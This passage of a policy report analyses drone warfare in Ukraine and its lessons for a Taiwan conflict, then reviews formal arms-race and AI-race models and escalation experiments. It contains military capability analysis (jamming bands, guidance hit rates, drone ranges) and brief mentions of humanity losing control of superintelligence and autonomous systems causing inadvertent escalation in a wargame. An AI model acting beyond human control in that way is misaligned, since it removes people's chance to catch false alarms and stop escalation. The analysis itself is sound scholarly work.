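| With guidance (CSIS) | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 | 2 |

Assuming that unguided drones succeed or fail independently of one another overstates the benefit of sending more, because an active jammer may stop them all.

In its summary, CSIS describes guided attacks as three to four times more likely to succeed, which is right only if the starting rate is 20 percent. A rise from 15 to 75 percent, also within its ranges, would be a fivefold gain. The figures draw on interviews with officers and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance systems. A "hit" means landing within a "reasonable radius", so a drone may hit a tank but miss its weakest point.

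Jajcay's records allow a rough check of CSIS's range. About 63 of every 100 sorties escaped jamming and interference, and 43 of those 63, or 68 percent, succeeded. If guidance had prevented every radio failure and changed nothing else, the team's overall success rate would have been about the same 68 percent. CSIS's range is believable only if guidance defeats nearly all jamming or also corrects many of the pilots' mistakes.

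How much money guidance saves depends on the team's hit rate without it. At $500 a drone, a team with a 15 percent hit rate spends about $3,300 per hit. Guidance that raised the rate to 75 percent would save this team money as long as it added less than $2,000 to each drone. For Jajcay's team, the limit would have been about $370.

National totals suggest that AI guidance had not greatly raised the average hit rate by 2025. Ukraine claimed 819,737 drone strikes on Russian targets that year, according to Army Technology (2026), or about one for every three of Molloy's 2.4 million drones. The true rate for FPVs was probably lower, since the total includes strikes by reusable bombers, and Ukraine gives units points for hits, which encourages them to overcount. In 2024, only 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine ordered were AI-assisted. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones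 Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use of AI guidance on FPVs to 2025 and on longer-range drones to 2026, and argues that it has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described.

### How much the drones decide

By late 2026 target lock was common in Ukraine, and some drones could find their own way to an area, but a person usually still chose the target. Most of these drones therefore fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August that all the systems in use kept significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. In January, VTC News reported that drones under full human control still caused most of the casualties.

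The Hornet is a one-way attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, a company that Schmidt founded. Ukraine fired more than 10,000 of them in three months, according to a defence source cited in Rozouvan (2026), *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, and most of the strikes used "AI guidance and targeting". That phrase could mean either that the software followed a truck an operator had marked on a screen or that the software found the truck itself.

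Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, described something closer to the second. He told the BBC that Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 160 kilometres away, and that AI directs them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). A Hornet used that way is an autonomous weapon under both the Pentagon's definition and the reading that the chair of the UN expert group gave in September. But Hornets carry a Starlink satellite terminal that connects them to an operator, so the same drone may be autonomous on one mission and not on the next. The public evidence does not show how often Hornets are used in each way.

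Ukrainian specialists see reasons to keep a human operator. One says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop a fault and endanger civilians or its own side. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the drone in NPR's test, expects pressure to remove the operator. He argues that if Russia lets AI make decisions and Ukraine refuses to, Ukraine will lose because human control is too slow. Azhnyuk sells such drones, but commanders who have lost many drones to jamming have little reason to disagree.

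### Supply roads, ships and airfields

FPV drones have made it very dangerous to move within 15 to 25 kilometres of the front, and neither army can gather large forces there. In spring 2026 Ukraine extended the danger much further behind the front. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes Hornets and similar drones hunting fuel trucks on highways more than 100 kilometres from it. Russian forces gained an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, compared with 9.8 in the same months of 2025.

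Drones were only part of the reason. Ukraine had spent months destroying Russian radars and air defences, its planning had improved, and SpaceX had cut Russian troops off from Starlink. The Institute for the Study of War expects the advantage to last only until Russia adapts.

Ukraine's sea drone attacks are the closest thing to a test of drones against an invasion fleet. Operators use a satellite link to steer the drones, which are small, fast boats full of explosives. In February 2024 groups of these drones sank the Russian missile ship *Ivanovets* and, two weeks later, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov*. The drone attacks and missile strikes together led Russia to move most of its Black Sea Fleet from Sevastopol to ports further east.

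The boats have since gained other uses. In 2026 Ukraine for the first time shot down a Russian long-range drone with an interceptor launched from a sea drone, according to Kyiv Post (2026). Aerial drones also attack shipping. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 21, 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine used them in June against Russian supply traffic across the Kerch Strait.

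Ukraine has shown that cheap boats can sink warships, including a landing ship. But it chose when to attack over several years, and usually hit ships that were alone or in harbour. A Chinese invasion fleet would cross the Taiwan Strait together, with escorts and helicopters, and the defenders would have to stop most of it within weeks.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airfields at once with more than 100 small drones. Agents had smuggled them into Russia inside wooden cabins on trucks, whose drivers did not know what they were carrying. One target, the Belaya air base in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Kyiv. According to Ukraine, some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI. Donilon and a co-author write in *Foreign Affairs* that the Ukrainian government claimed to have knocked out about a third of Russia's long-range bombers.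 American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed around ten.

The drones flew only a few kilometres, so the attack depended on getting them near their targets in secret. For the Pacific, it mainly reinforces the warning from CSIS's war games about parked aircraft. Either side could try something similar, but it would be difficult to repeat after the first day because guards would search every truck near an airfield.

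### What the Pentagon and the PLA have learned

Vincent reports that Hegseth justified the Autonomous Warfare Command by arguing that Ukraine had shown the value of adapting quickly rather than of any one type of drone. The history of jamming supports his argument. In 2023 most FPV drones used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Within about two years they had spread across the range from 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and Russia did not have enough jammers to cover it all. Ukrainian engineers also make major changes to long-range drones every four to six weeks.

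The X2, a drone made by the American company Skydio, did badly in Ukraine. It used fixed frequencies because the Pentagon's requirements dated from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times before and during the development of a replacement that can resist jamming and fly without satellite navigation. About a thousand Skydio drones have gone to Ukraine, according to CSIS.

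RAND researchers Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) draw a different lesson in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*. They suggest that large quantities of cheap drones could help the United States deter or defeat an opponent with bigger forces. The Drone Dominance programme rests on a similar idea. That idea is harder to apply against China than against Russia because China's drone industry is so large.

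The United States has been slower to learn the defensive lesson. Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell, who wrote the Hellscape proposal for Taiwan, argue that American forces lack the defences, doctrine and urgency to counter enemy drones (summarised in Small Wars Journal's *CNAS Insights*, 2026).

PLA analysts have studied the same war and often reached similar conclusions. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Watching Beijing Watching Moscow*, they want drones in every phase of a landing on Taiwan, as well as defences against swarms, and they think the outcome will depend on how well weapons and networks work together rather than on any single weapon. *China Accelerates Modernization* (2025), a US Army intelligence paper, describes how the war also strengthened the PLA's existing interest in jamming. Ukraine's use of Starlink particularly impressed Chinese analysts. In *PLA Assessments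 on the Centrality of Space Power in Ukraine*, Cheung (2026) found calls across the PLA and the defence industry for China's own networks of low-orbit satellites and for navigation that can survive attack.

The PLA has brought some of this into its training. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Chinese state television showed a navy unit practising with ships' missiles and other defences against several waves of very low-flying attack drones. The exercise is weak evidence of skill because the PLA chose to broadcast it, but it shows that the navy expects the kind of attack Taiwan and the United States are planning.

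The PLA may also have learned the wrong lessons. It was investing in swarms and large drones before 2022, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) argues that institutional habit may lead it to overlook evidence that does not fit that approach. It could end up with advanced drones that are poorly suited to a long war of attrition. The institute allows that the Chinese approach may prove better. The preference for larger drones looks sensible over the Taiwan Strait, where small FPVs have too little range.

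### Testing the lessons against the Pacific

Most of Ukraine's drones lack the range to be useful to forces based outside Taiwan. The Hornet is more promising, with a range of 150 kilometres according to the Institute for the Study of War and more than 200 according to Rozouvan's source. It could reach across most of the strait from Taiwan's west coast, but it could not reach the strait from Kadena or Guam. Ukraine has also tested drones at ranges of more than 3,000 kilometres, which is farther than the distance from Guam to Taiwan. These are useful against fixed targets such as refineries, but at 200 kilometres an hour the flight from Guam would take over 13 hours, giving mobile targets time to move.

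Terminal guidance can keep up with a moving ship. One widely used Ukrainian system can follow vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour, and a ship at 15 knots travels at about 28. Getting a drone close enough to see the ship is harder, because ships can spread out, while trucks keep to roads that drones can patrol. Drones also can't navigate over open water by matching the ground to stored images. A ship is large and stands out against the sea, but software trained on Russian trucks would need new data to recognise it.

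Bad weather would hinder both sides. Wind and rain ground small drones, but rough seas also stop landing craft, so China would probably choose a calm period that suited Taiwan's drones as well. Fog is more of a problem for the defender. Molloy describes how a Russian column drove into Pokrovsk in November 2025 under dense fog that blinded Ukrainian drones. Ships with radar could cross the strait in similar conditions. Low-flying drones are harder to detect over water. Near Odesa, Ukrainian defences sometimes detect them only as they approach the coast, according to Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone*. This could help drones attacking a fleet off Taiwan.

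Ukraine's air defence is a less encouraging comparison for Taiwan. In December 2025, about 17 percent of the long-range drones Russia launched at Ukraine hit something, or 28 percent if only armed types count, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. By May 2026 Ukraine was stopping 92 percent, Molloy reports. In the salvo calculation for Taiwan, ships that fire two interceptors at each drone stop almost the same share, and too few drones hit to do much damage. Ukraine can shoot at drones over hundreds of kilometres and has cheap interceptor drones, while a ship has only minutes to respond. But Chinese destroyers carry better radars and missiles than most Ukrainian units.

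The largest difference between Ukraine and Taiwan may be resupply. Ukraine receives weapons by road and rail from Poland and buys many of its motors, magnets and fibre-optic spools from China. Taiwan could lose its sea routes and would be fighting China, which makes those parts. Taiwan's goal of 180,000 drones a year by 2028 is less than Ukraine used in an average month of 2025. Taiwan would also face a stronger industrial opponent. AEI's *The Future of War* notes that Russia lags far behind China in producing modern weapons in large numbers.

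The Pentagon's favourite lesson from Ukraine, rapid adaptation, is hard to apply to Taiwan. Ukraine adapts quickly because new drones reach the front every day. Drones stockpiled on Taiwan would have radios and guidance chosen before the war, and Chinese engineers would start looking for weaknesses as soon as they captured one. Taiwan could update software and swap some parts in local workshops, so it would do better to store drones with replaceable radios and cameras than large numbers of sealed ones. Satellite links would help with updates and control, but China would try to jam or destroy them.

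### Revolution or evolution

Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution* (CNAS, 2024) argued that drones had changed the war without revolutionising it. Most drones had human pilots, they did not work together in large networks, and their small size limited them to local effects. Both sides also adapted so quickly that neither gained a decisive edge.

Some of that is now out of date. Software now often flies a drone's final approach to its target, and strikes on highways and refineries have effects far from the front. Since August 2025, all Ukrainian units have had to use Delta, a system that combines drone video with other battlefield data. The point about adaptation has held up better. Russia was first to use fibre-optic drones, Ukraine gained the lead in mid-range strikes, and no advantage has lasted long. Pettyjohn has since put more weight on the change in close combat. In The Cipher Brief's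 *What the US Can Learn from Ukraine's Drone Revolution*, she says small drones have "profoundly transformed" it, but still warns against drawing the wrong lessons.

Those who see a revolution think the change reaches further. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a "revolution in military affairs", a structural shift in how wars are fought, and will also shape wars between more advanced forces. It points to the trouble that Iranian drones have caused American and Gulf forces. Supporters can also cite the use of naval drones in the Black Sea. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The drone war in Ukraine is a warning the Indo-Pacific cannot ignore* argues that cheap naval drones could do great damage at the few Taiwanese beaches suited to a major landing.

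In *America's Drone Delusion*, Bronk (2025) rejects the comparison between Ukraine and the Pacific, arguing that a war between the United States and China would be fought mainly in the air and at sea, with land fighting confined to islands. Bronk adds that even in Ukraine, heavy glide bombs threaten dug-in troops more than drones do. Pettyjohn (2025) argues similarly in *Foreign Affairs* that most drones lack the range for a Pacific war and that cheap ones cannot get through China's air defences.

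These arguments are strongest against the idea that American forces could fly in with cheap drones and use them instead of ships, fighters and long-range missiles. They are weaker against drones already on Taiwan, which Pettyjohn's own Hellscape proposal relies on. The two camps disagree more about the hundreds of kilometres of sea around Taiwan than about its beaches, and the war in Ukraine's only evidence on fighting at sea comes from the Black Sea.

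Time may matter as much as distance. Jamming was a serious problem in Ukraine by 2023, but terminal guidance did not spread widely until 2025. In most of CSIS's games, the fate of a landing on Taiwan was clear within a month, and both sides would fight that month largely with the drones and software they had on the first day. Army Recognition's *China Adapts Russia-Ukraine War Lessons to Shape Taiwan Invasion Planning* reports that the PLA now expects a longer war. In a longer war, the advantage would shift towards whichever side could keep building and changing its drones, which would be China unless supplies reached Taiwan.

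## Formal models of racing and caution

War games and the fighting in Ukraine help show how autonomous weapons perform, but the claim that competition makes governments careless with them rests largely on theory. Much of that theory consists of mathematical models in which each side chooses how much to arm or how many precautions to take. Researchers can use a model to prove that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, but they still have to check whether those assumptions describe the Pentagon or the PLA.

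### When arming settles down and when it runs away

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began working on the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He described an arms race between two countries, with arms levels x and y, in a pair of equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a country's arms grow. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, which is how much a country's existing arms slow its further buying. The constants g and h stand for grievances, which lead a country to arm regardless of how many arms the other side has.

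Arming levels off if ab is greater than kl, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction, and otherwise grows without limit. In the table, two identical countries each start with 20 units of arms and have a grievance of 5 units a year. The second case swaps the values for reaction and fatigue and keeps everything else the same.

| Year | Reaction 0.1, fatigue 0.2 | Reaction 0.2, fatigue 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
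| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 39 | 140 |
| 20 | 46 | 467 |
| 30 | 49 | 1,356 |
| Eventually | 50 | No limit |

An arms race can stabilise even if one country reacts strongly to the other's arms, provided the other reacts weakly enough. Suppose the first country's reaction coefficient is 0.3, the second's is 0.1, and both have a fatigue coefficient of 0.2. The product of the fatigue coefficients, ab, is 0.04, which is larger than the product of the reaction coefficients, kl, at 0.03. Both countries' arms therefore stop growing, but not until they reach 250 and 150 units.

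The grievance term, g, matters when judging how much of America's weapons buying is a response to China. In the first case in the table, a country that ignored its rival's arms would stop at g/a, or 25 units, so the reaction to the rival accounts for half of the final 50. For American drones, g would include the lessons of Ukraine and the influence of industry, while ky would represent the response to Chinese weapons.

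Nobody has reliable values for these terms. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that rapid growth on both sides can come from a reaction to each other, from pressures inside each country or from a response to a third country. All three produce similar figures. The third explanation is plausible here because the United States and China have both been studying the war in Ukraine. Smith also reports that most surveys of the research find little evidence that military spending follows stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both tested nuclear weapons.

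Slow decisions can upset a balance that would otherwise hold. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag to a version of Richardson's equations and finds that the equilibrium becomes unstable once the lag passes a threshold. One possible result is a "chronic arms race" that never settles. Defence budgets have long lags, so governments often buy weapons to meet a threat as it looked several years earlier.

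Richardson did not think runaway growth was inevitable. Smith quotes his remark that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

### Trading safety for speed

Richardson's equations model the quantity of arms but not how carefully anyone develops them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that care in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down.

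The team with the highest score wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team therefore values a rival's success as much as its own when e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose team Blue has a capability of 0.8 and team Red 0.6, both teams know these numbers, and enmity is 1. Red would rather win with almost no precautions than lose, because losing is worth nothing to it. Blue therefore has to keep its score at 0.6, the most Red could reach. This limits Blue's safety level to 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

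If enmity falls to 0.5, Blue can raise its safety to 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.4. Red could match that score by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but a win would then be worth only 0.2 to Red. Losing to Blue is also worth 0.2, because Blue succeeds 40 percent of the time and Red values that success at 0.5. Red therefore gains nothing by cutting its safety, and the chance of disaster drops to 60 percent. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

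The result changes if each team knows only its own capability, c. Each team then chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With two teams and full enmity (e = 1), this is c/2, so Blue chooses 0.4 and wins with a 60 percent risk of disaster.

When the n teams do not know even their own capabilities, they all choose the same safety level, s. Suppose one team lowers its safety slightly, by ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But the 1/n chance of winning it already had is now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5.

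The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same with half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same as the first row with five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
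| The same as the first row with twice the range of capability (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity (e) always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. A wider range of capability (μ) also lowers it, because skipping precautions is then less likely to change who wins. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but if each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and μ is 5, going from two teams to five cuts it from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. The risk falls because only weak teams skip precautions in that situation, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

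In every row, the risk is lowest when the competitors know nobody's capabilities, not even their own. The model is useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk, but its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real governments.

### What each side knows about its rival

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If the two sides have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

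exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 88 percent when m is 10 and almost 100 percent when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then buys a much better chance of victory.

Knowing a rival's progress can raise or lower the risk. When Blue learned that Red was close behind, the risk from Blue's project rose from 60 to 80 percent. If Red's capability had been only 0.2, learning this would have allowed Blue to be more cautious, and the risk would have fallen to 40 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous overall only when the race is highly decisive. In the example they plot, which has strong enmity, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when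 m reaches 6.

They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed it was behind but did not know the true gap, and the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 publicly showed that the two countries were close, and it also led Washington to speed up. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without starting a race.

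Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it independently, and other explanations are possible. South Africa's neighbours, for example, had little means of building nuclear weapons. The American atomic bomb project is also open to more than one explanation. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. As the uncertainty shrank, the American government put far more money into the project and scientists stopped publishing their results. This fits a rise in decisiveness, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which greatly increased enmity.

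The United States and China each have some reason to think they are behind. American officials worry about China's drone factories, and many Chinese military authors have written that China trails in AI. In this model, a state takes the greatest risks when it rates its own capability as low and cannot see its rival's. Secrecy about Replicator and displays of unproven machines in Beijing could therefore encourage haste.

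In Ukraine, neither side has kept a technical lead in drones for long, so a few months gained by skipping tests would probably not decide the outcome. This weakens the incentive to skip them. The incentive would be stronger just before a war over Taiwan that both sides expected to be short.

### When safer weapons bring more risk

Better safety technology can encourage states to field weapons they would otherwise have held back. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe call this risk compensation in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy a technology before they can control its dangers.

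For example, a navy might choose between a fully autonomous drone boat, with a 20 percent chance of causing a serious accident, and a more limited boat with a 5 percent chance. The autonomous boat improves the navy's chance of winning a war by 10 percentage points, and the navy considers an accident as bad as a defeat. It chooses the limited boat, because the autonomous one adds 15 points of accident risk for 10 points of advantage.

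Engineers then cut the autonomous boat's accident risk to 12 percent. That is only 7 points higher than the limited boat's, so the navy switches to it, and the chance of an accident rises from 5 to 12 percent. Further improvements lower the risk, but it stays above 5 percent until the autonomous boat is as safe as the limited one. If the navy had been using the autonomous boat from the start, every improvement would have lowered the risk.

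The effect is therefore strongest for weapons that states are holding back because they are dangerous. Software that reliably distinguished warships from fishing boats might lead a government to let drones hunt for targets without a radio link. The drones could make fewer mistakes per attack but carry out many more attacks on their own. Governments can limit this by restricting where and when commanders use the improved weapon.

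Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that a close race can be less dangerous than one in which a hostile state is somewhat behind. If that state is still capable, it may gamble on a technology it does not fully understand, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to wait. In this model, American limits on chip exports could reduce the danger if they left China far behind, but increase it if they left China slightly behind and more hostile.

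### Speed in a crisis

Even weapons developed with great care can create pressure for hasty decisions in a crisis, because that pressure depends on whether striking first gives an advantage. In the formal model in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), peace is the only outcome when defence has an extreme advantage, and war is the only outcome when offence has one.

The economist Thomas Schelling described the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as a reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun comes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because the other might, and each knows the other is making the same calculation.

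In a numerical example of this logic, a government loses nothing if neither side attacks, 40 if it strikes first and 100 if its rival does. If it thinks the rival will strike with probability p, it loses 100p on average by waiting, so it should wait as long as p is below 40 percent. If faster weapons make a first strike more effective and reduce the loss from striking first to 20, that threshold falls to 20 percent. The rival's threshold falls too, so each side has more reason to expect an attack, which raises p.

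Speed is another reason to delegate the decision to fire to machines. Suppose missiles and drones can destroy a coastal battery in five minutes, but its officers need ten minutes to confirm an attack and order a reply. Software that fires back in seconds gives the battery a chance to respond. This may calm a crisis initially, because the attacker gains less by striking first. But it also removes the ten minutes in which someone might have noticed a false alarm.

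Small error rates add up when many systems are on alert. If 20 automatic batteries each have a one-in-10,000 chance per day of firing by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken shot in a 30-day crisis is about 6 percent. Whether that shot starts a war depends on what it hits and how quickly the other side's systems respond.

Horowitz applied these ideas to autonomous weapons in *When Speed Kills* (2019), which considers the weapons' speed and the loss of human control over battlefield choices. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) extend the argument to advanced AI in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warning that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear is unjustified. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power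 Conflict and AI Risk*, list shorter decision times among five factors that recur in different routes to catastrophe, though they study mainly smaller wars.

The incentive to strike first calls for different remedies than a development race does. An enemy can gain by striking first at parked aircraft or warehouses full of drones, and slowing research would do little to change that. Shelters and dispersal reduce the gain, and a government that expects its forces to survive a first strike can wait for a human decision.

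### How well the race models fit drones

The race models assume one winner and a disaster that everyone shares. These assumptions suit a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues argue that at most one country could win such a race, while humanity could lose control of the result. They also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue from a mathematical model that even in such a race, self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

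The competition to field drones has no comparable point at which one side wins. Both countries can own large numbers of them, and the one that deploys a new type first may lose its advantage when the other copies or jams it. Most failures also hurt mainly the owner. A drone that crashes wastes money, and one that attacks the wrong vehicle may kill its own side's soldiers.

One change to Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the original model, two teams with full enmity, μ at 1 and no knowledge of anyone's capability run a 50 percent risk of disaster. If a failed project instead harms only the team that built it, and the other team values this outcome at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, then coming second is less bad because the winner may fail. Each team raises its safety from 0.5 to two-thirds, and the risk of failure falls to 33 percent,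 though competition still leads both teams to cut some corners.

The score c − s also counts every precaution as a handicap. But some precautions improve a weapon's performance, such as those that keep a drone from losing its way or hitting a decoy. Kempkey and colleagues similarly say that wartime pressure to deploy unsafe AI depends on how much safety reduces speed and capability, and on how strongly users prefer reliable and predictable systems.

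Militaries therefore have good reasons of their own to prevent malfunctions. They have weaker reasons to prevent harm from weapons that work as designed, such as a drone that correctly identifies a Chinese radar and destroys it before anyone has considered how Beijing will react. Testing for accuracy would not catch that problem, and requiring human approval might delay attacks in battle. Self-interest also does not fully protect against malfunctions, because the managers who set deadlines seldom use the weapons themselves. The V-22's managers, for example, skipped tests even though American crews would bear the risk.

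An unintended war between the United States and China would be a disaster for both, so the race models do apply to that part of the risk. Either side could start one by mistake, whether or not it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model to cases where the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. If both count equally, enmity is at its maximum and neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each side chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, provided it was already taking some risk. This is because caution slows only the side that takes it, while both sides share the benefit.

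The models give more reason to expect governments to neglect the risk of escalation than to neglect basic reliability. They can't show how large the effect is, because that requires evidence about which tests, staff and rules each government has kept or dropped.

### Arms races and war in the historical record

Several researchers have used historical data to study whether arms races lead to war. Their findings are relevant to the older claim that preparing for war preserves peace, but they cannot show whether racing makes governments careless, because the studies count wars rather than skipped tests.

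Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, measured how fast both sides in a dispute had been arming and found that 23 of 28 disputes preceded by an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of 71 others. Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate this and criticised Wallace's coding. He objected that the index could also count a build-up by one side alone, and that Wallace had split the two world wars into many pairs of countries, which supplied most of the cases in which an arms race preceded a war.

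In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tested whether arms races make disputes more likely to escalate, pairing different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. The link was positive and significant in every combination, and it held when she removed the pairs of disputing states from the world wars. Steven Miller's *simple tests for arms races war* (2025) lists the earlier counts alongside a new one covering 2,324 confrontations between rival states.

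| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

The difference Diehl found is small enough to be due to chance. In the studies other than Wallace's, about a quarter or fewer of the confrontations that followed an arms race ended in war. That rate is still two to three times higher than the rate without an arms race, which gives little support to the idea that mutual arming keeps the peace. But arms races are a poor explanation of war in general, since 180 of the 200 wars in Miller's data had no mutual build-up beforehand. Miller describes the new measure of build-ups as unfinished.

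None of these counts establishes that arms races cause wars. States arm when they already expect a fight, so bitter disputes could cause both the arms races and the wars. Suppose that 30 percent of bitter confrontations and 5 percent of mild ones become wars, regardless of arms spending. If 60 percent of the confrontations that follow arms races are bitter, but only 12 percent of the others are, then war follows 20 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second. These rates nearly match Miller's result, even though arming has no effect in the example. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking for tests that could distinguish a direct link from an indirect or spurious one.

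The choice of cases could also hide successful deterrence, because these studies begin with disputes that had already become serious. They leave out any case where a build-up persuaded a rival not to start a dispute. The 1930s are the usual example of states arming too slowly to deter their rivals. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* attributes the Second World War to the failure of France, Britain and the United States to arm faster than Germany, Italy and Japan.

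The average may not apply to the United States and China. Their spending may not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race. Both also have nuclear weapons, and according to a review by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Sample found no higher risk of war from races that involved nuclear build-ups or took place between bitter rivals.

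## Experiments on escalation with people and language models

Researchers cannot separate the effect of weapons from the effect of the disputes that led to war by counting past wars. In an experiment, they can change one detail of a crisis, such as whether a lost aircraft had a pilot, and keep everything else the same. Experiments are less realistic, however, because participants do not face the consequences of starting a war.

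### Lost drones and fast machines

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran games of this kind for *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Groups of national security professionals managed a fictional crisis in which an opponent shot down one of their aircraft, either a crewed plane or a drone. The groups that lost a drone showed more restraint than those that lost a crew. Lin-Greenberg argues that leaders feel less pressure to retaliate when no one has been killed.

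A real incident in June 2019 fits this pattern. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off the strikes planned in response. He said it would have made "a big difference" if someone had been on board, but he also cited the number of Iranians the strikes might have killed.

The games involved few groups, so they are better evidence of how players reasoned than of how large the effect is. They also compared responses to a single loss. A government may send drones to places where it would not risk a crew, and the additional shootdowns could raise the overall risk of serious fighting even if each one is less likely to start it. Suppose crewed patrols lead to two shootdowns a year, each with a 10 percent chance of starting serious fighting. The yearly risk is 19 percent. If drone patrols lead to ten shootdowns a year, each with a 3 percent chance, the yearly risk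 is 26 percent.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, examines what happens when machines as well as people make decisions. It describes a game about a future confrontation in East Asia in which both sides, including the United States and China, had many autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines, and some changed that level of autonomy to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation.

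Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, because a country that puts its own people in danger shows it is committed. This conflicts with the argument that drones would make American intervention over Taiwan more believable. Both effects are plausible, and a single game cannot show which is stronger or how often machine speed would cause escalation.

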